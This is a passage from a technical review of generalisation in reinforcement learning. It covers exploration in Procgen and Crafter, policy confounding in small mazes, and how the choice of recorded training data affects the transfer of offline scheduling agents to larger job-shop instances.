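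When Jiang and colleagues tested parts of the method separately, adding only the disagreement bonus to the quantile agent helped more than adding only the varied exploration strengths, and the full method did better than either. Two other exploration methods that work well on Atari made DQN worse on Procgen, apparently because they also steered the agent towards outcomes that more experience could not make predictable. Noisy networks were the best of the existing alternatives but did worse than EDE.

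The same idea worked in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. Replacing only Rainbow's exploration method raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%, compared with 4.6% for PPO. Crafter has no separate test worlds, so the gain shows faster learning across varied worlds rather than better transfer. The Procgen results are open to a similar doubt. As Jiang and colleagues point out, better exploration also helps an agent learn its training levels, which can raise its score on new levels without reducing overfitting. They did not give PPO the new exploration method, so the comparison doesn't show which family would score higher if both explored equally well.

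The scheduling study of Corrêa and colleagues allows a rough check on the effect of exploration, because noisy DQN explores differently from plain DQN. When both trained on 6×6 instances, the noisy agent did worse on all three job-shop benchmarks and better on both flexible ones. Better exploration may matter more in flexible problems, where the agent has more moves to choose from. But exploring a 6×6 instance can never produce a state with 20 jobs, so it can only help indirectly with larger instances.

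### How an agent's habits create a shortcut

An agent can also lose knowledge it once had. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe in *Bad Habits* how this happens when the agent's own behaviour correlates two otherwise unconnected things. They call this policy confounding.

One of their examples is a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It must then walk to the right and enter the goal of the same colour, which earns 1 point, while the wrong goal costs 1 point and each step costs 0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour. A shortcut develops in four steps:

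1. Early in training, the agent wanders. It can be anywhere in the maze after either signal, so it needs to remember the colour to choose the right goal.
2. It learns an efficient routine. After a green signal it moves up and follows the upper path, and after a purple signal it moves down and follows the lower path.
3. From then on, its location gives away the colour. A network that forgets the signal after the first move still earns full reward, and nothing in the new training data corrects it.
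4. In the test, a patch of ice pushes the agent from one path to the other. An agent that saw green is now on the lower path and heads for the purple goal.

Suau and colleagues checked whether PPO's network had stopped using the signal. They swapped green for purple in the network's record of past observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected the agent's choice near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it affected the agent's choice only at the starting position.

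They ran PPO and DQN ten times each in this maze and in two other small environments. In Key2Door, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, picks up a key nearby and opens a door at the other end. It can't see whether it has the key, and in the test it starts near the door without one. In Diversion, the agent learns to walk along the top row of a two-row grid, and in the test an obstacle forces it into the bottom row. The agent can see which row it is in, so the shortcut can form even when nothing is hidden from it.

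In all three worlds, PPO's test score rose, then fell as the agent settled into its routine. DQN with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps stayed optimal in both the original and the altered worlds. With a buffer of 10,000 steps, its test score also fell.

The buffer size mattered because DQN stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. From step 30,000, the small buffer contained only the agent's settled behaviour, while the large one held some exploratory steps until step 120,000. PPO has no such buffer and trains only on experience collected by its latest policies.

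In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer transferred well if it kept taking 10% of its actions at random, and PPO's test score stopped falling when Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The same changes helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door, probably because one random step takes the agent into Diversion's bottom row, while a few random steps rarely leave it beside the door without a key.

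These results are evidence against the idea that value-based agents always transfer worse. But the worlds are tiny, and Suau and colleagues did not try to measure how common the problem is in realistic tasks. They also studied only situations that could have occurred in the training world, which excludes larger instances.

Buffer size doesn't explain the scheduling results well. By the end of training, a value-based scheduler's buffer held the latest 19% of its experience on 6×6 job-shop instances and the latest 2% on 20×10 instances. Yet the ranking of the agents trained on 20×10 carried over best to Taillard's benchmark, when it should have changed most if a narrow buffer had caused the losses there. Those agents also trained on a new random instance every epoch, so their data varied in a way that data from a single fixed maze does not.

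PPO's data may have been even more varied, because it attempted each training instance 20 times and could compare many partial schedules for the same jobs. Giving the value-based agents the same number of attempts would show how much of PPO's advantage on Taillard came from the repeated attempts.

### When the test instance is partly hidden

Even an agent with good training data will be unsure about some test instances, and the best behaviour under uncertainty can differ from the best behaviour in training. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map. In the training zoos, reading the map is better because the robot can learn every map perfectly. In new zoos, looking through the windows is safer if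 the robot reads fewer than 95% of the maps correctly.

One experiment used a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to say which of ten types it is. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. On the training pictures, the best policy names the right type immediately. DQN learned to do this, but when it misjudged a new picture, it repeated its wrong answer because the picture had not changed and the same action still had the highest predicted value.

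Suppose an agent correctly judges that a new picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% of being a coat and 10% of being a dress, and the game stops after 20 guesses. These are the average scores of three ways to play:

| Way of guessing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | −8.0 |
| Pick at random each time, with those probabilities | −1.9 |
| Say "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | −0.5 |

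Always saying "shirt" scores 0 in 60% of games and −20 in the rest. Working through the list scores −1 for a coat and −2 for a dress. All three methods would score 0 on training pictures that the agent knows with certainty, so training doesn't favor the better ones. In the actual experiment, Ghosh and colleagues gave DQN's classifier two other ways to guess. One switched to random guesses after the first mistake, and the other ruled out wrong answers one by one. Both did as well as ordinary DQN in training and better on new pictures.

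The general argument treats the test as a draw from all the problems that are consistent with the agent's training experience D. If the agent starts with accurate beliefs about which problems are likely, the expected test return of a policy π is

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where M is one possible problem and J with subscript M is the policy's return on it. The agent doesn't know which M it faces, so the test is like a problem with hidden information, even if the screen shows everything a perfect player would need. In such problems, the best policy may have to remember what it has tried, and a random policy can beat every fixed one that has no memory. Ghosh and colleagues trained an ensemble of policies to allow for this uncertainty, and it improved on standard methods in several Procgen games.

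This argument could favour PPO wherever it samples its actions at test time and DQN takes its top choice. But in the scheduling study, every agent, including PPO, took its top choice, so randomness at test time can't explain why PPO rose on the benchmarks. A scheduler also can't get stuck repeating one wrong choice, because each operation is removed from the list of moves once it is scheduled.

A scheduler can still benefit from several attempts if it samples many complete schedules and keeps the shortest. On Taillard's benchmark, van Remmerden and colleagues found that this reduced the average gap of DANIEL, a scheduler trained with PPO, from 18.2% to 14.4%, and their own agent's gap from 15.2% to 11.7%. Both agents improved by about the same amount, and DANIEL still had the larger gap.

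### Random schedules against good ones

When an agent learns from recorded data, researchers can choose what it sees rather than let its own behaviour determine this. In the same 2025 study, van Remmerden and colleagues trained a scheduler called CDQAC on different sets of recorded schedules for the same 500 instances of each training size. Its critic learns to predict the returns of the recorded moves, and its policy network learns to favour moves with high predicted returns. The policy network chooses the moves at test time, so CDQAC is not value-based in the way DQN is.

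The agent can't try moves that are missing from the data, so its critic could badly overrate one and no experience would correct the error. Training therefore includes a penalty that lowers the critic's predictions for missing moves, a precaution known as pessimism.

The schedules came from simple priority rules, a genetic algorithm, both, or random choices. The table shows results for the flexible problem, averaged over new random instances and public benchmarks. Coverage is the number of different state-action pairs in the data, relative to the number in the data from priority rules.

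| Source of training schedules | Gap of the best source method | Coverage | Gap of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rules | 14.1% | 1.0 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.7% | 3.0 | 13.1% |
| Both | 6.7% | 4.0 | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 28.2% | 7.7 | 10.7% |

The agent trained on random schedules performed best, even though those schedules were by far the worst. Training on the genetic algorithm's schedules produced the worst agent, although they were the best schedules and covered three times as many combinations as those from priority rules. Van Remmerden and colleagues suggest that the genetic algorithm's data contained too few bad moves for the agent to learn what to avoid.

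The results for agents trained on 15×10 instances are more informative because they separate new instances of that size from the benchmarks. Hurink's benchmark has three sets of 40 instances. On average, an operation can run on little more than one machine in the edata set, about two in rdata, and more in vdata.

| Training schedules, gap in % | New 15×10 | Brandimarte | Hurink edata | Hurink rdata | Hurink vdata |
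|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rules | 12.2 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| Genetic algorithm | 12.3 | 19.6 | 23.5 | 14.4 | 7.5 |
| Both | 12.3 | 14.8 | 18.0 | 11.4 | 3.5 |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 10.8 | 3.2 |

All four agents were almost equally good on new instances from the training generator, but their gaps on edata differed by up to nine points. The method, network and training instances were the same, so the difference came from the recorded schedules alone. This is the best evidence in scheduling that an agent's experience affects its transfer with little effect on its in-distribution score. The size of the effect is uncertain because the agents trained on the genetic algorithm's data had a standard deviation of 6.2 points on edata over their four runs, compared with 0.6 for the agents trained on random data.

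The amount of coverage can't be the whole explanation, and the kind of variety seems to matter more. Van Remmerden and colleagues also trained agents on 1% of the random data, one schedule per instance. These schedules almost certainly covered far fewer combinations than the full data from priority rules, yet the agents performed nearly as well as those trained on all the random data.

The benefit also largely disappeared on the ordinary job-shop problem, where PPO made its clearest gains in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. For agents trained on 10×5 instances, the average gap on Taillard ranged from 15.9% with random data to 17.1% with data from the genetic algorithm. On Demirkol, data from the genetic algorithm gave the smallest gap, 25.9%, and random data gave the second smallest, 26.4%. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

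CDQAC also overtook DANIEL, which was trained with PPO, on larger instances. On new 10×5 flexible instances, DANIEL had a gap of 10.9% and CDQAC, trained on random schedules, had a gap of 11.6%. When the same agents were tested on 40×10 instances, CDQAC led by 3.2% to 3.7%, and it also led on Brandimarte and all three Hurink sets. Van Remmerden and colleagues suspect that agents such as DANIEL overfit to their training distribution. The margins are small and come from single training runs, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of training data.

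### When more varied data makes transfer worse

An earlier study found that the same change in the data can help one learning method and harm another. van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling*, recorded 100 optimal or near-optimal schedules per instance size. They also made a noisy version of the data, in which about half of the schedules contained some random moves. They trained a quantile version of DQN and a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent, which chooses moves with its policy network. They compared both with the PPO scheduler of Zhang and colleagues, which learns from its own trials. These are the average gaps of the agents trained on 6×6 job-shop instances:

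| Agent | Training data | New 6×6 | 50×20 | 100×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile DQN | Expert | 14.5% | 22.5% | 8.8% |
| Quantile DQN | Noisy | 14.5% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| SAC | Expert | 14.5% | 27.4% | 10.7% |
| SAC | Noisy | 14.3% | 41.3% | 18.6% |
| PPO | Its own trials | 15.8% | 22.7% | 9.4% |

The SAC agent trained on noisy data had the lowest gap on new 6×6 instances and by far the highest on the larger ones. Adding noise, which should have improved its coverage, raised its gap at 50×20 from 27.4% to 41.3%, though the same noise slightly helped the value-based agent. When the SAC agent trained on noisy 30×20 schedules, its gap at 50×20 was only 21.7%, so the method could produce good schedules for large instances.

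These results are almost the opposite of those in Schröder and colleagues' routing study, where SAC transferred best and DQN transferred poorly. Van Remmerden and colleagues think the value-based agent did better because it predicted a distribution of returns. That is plausible, but the agents also differed in how they chose moves, and separating the two explanations would require testing a SAC agent with a distributional critic. CDQAC later combined a distributional critic with a policy network and transferred well, but it used a different network and different data.

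### Where the gaps in the data fall

The pattern of what is missing might explain why random schedules work so well, if quantity doesn't. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, July 2026) studied this question for pessimism, which lowers an agent's predictions wherever its data has gaps. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that too much pessimism does little harm to generalisation if it treats equivalent situations alike. Researchers had often assumed that it was harmful.

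The experiment uses a two-joint robot arm whose hand has to reach the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder is at one of four points spaced evenly around the circle, and in the test it can be anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so an agent that learns this symmetry can solve the task from every shoulder position.

Two theorems apply to infinitely wide networks that learn to copy a given set of pessimistic values. The first shows that if the values respect the symmetry and leave a large enough margin between the best action and the others, the agent is very likely to act optimally in every test position. The required margin doesn't depend on how pessimistic the values are. The second shows that in some problems, mildly pessimistic values that break the symmetry lead to perfect training results and bad test results.

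An experiment with ordinary networks had a consistent result. The amount of pessimism here is the largest difference between a true value and the lowered one, and a perfect score is about 1.

| Amount of pessimism | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, test | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
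| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

At a pessimism of 1, both kinds of agent were perfect in training, but only the symmetric ones transferred well. At 10, the asymmetric agents also failed in training, so that result is weaker evidence about transfer.

Recorded data is rarely symmetric, and Weltevrede and colleagues tried to correct this with rotated copies. They used an existing offline method to train agents on data from only one shoulder position. With poor-quality data, the average test score was 0.32. Adding rotated copies to the policy's training data raised it to 0.61. A consistency penalty, which trains the network to give the same output for a picture and its rotated copy, raised it to 0.85 without adding any new experience of the task.

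This may explain why a few random schedules were enough for CDQAC. A genetic algorithm systematically leaves out bad moves, whereas random choices leave out moves without favouring good or bad ones. With random data, pessimism would therefore apply more evenly to good and bad moves. Nobody has tested this in scheduling, and the robot-arm experiments cover one simple task whose symmetry the researchers knew in advance.

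Researchers could use a symmetry in scheduling to test whether unfamiliar processing times cause agents to fail. Doubling every processing time in an instance doubles the makespan of every schedule but leaves the best order of operations unchanged. A consistency penalty could train the network to give the same move probabilities for an instance and its doubled copy. An agent that learned this symmetry should cope better with Demirkol's instances, which have longer processing times than those in training. If agents trained this way improved on Demirkol but not on Taillard, where processing times stay in the training range, unfamiliar processing times would explain part of the loss on Demirkol. If neither score improved, the size of the instances or their routing would be a more likely cause.
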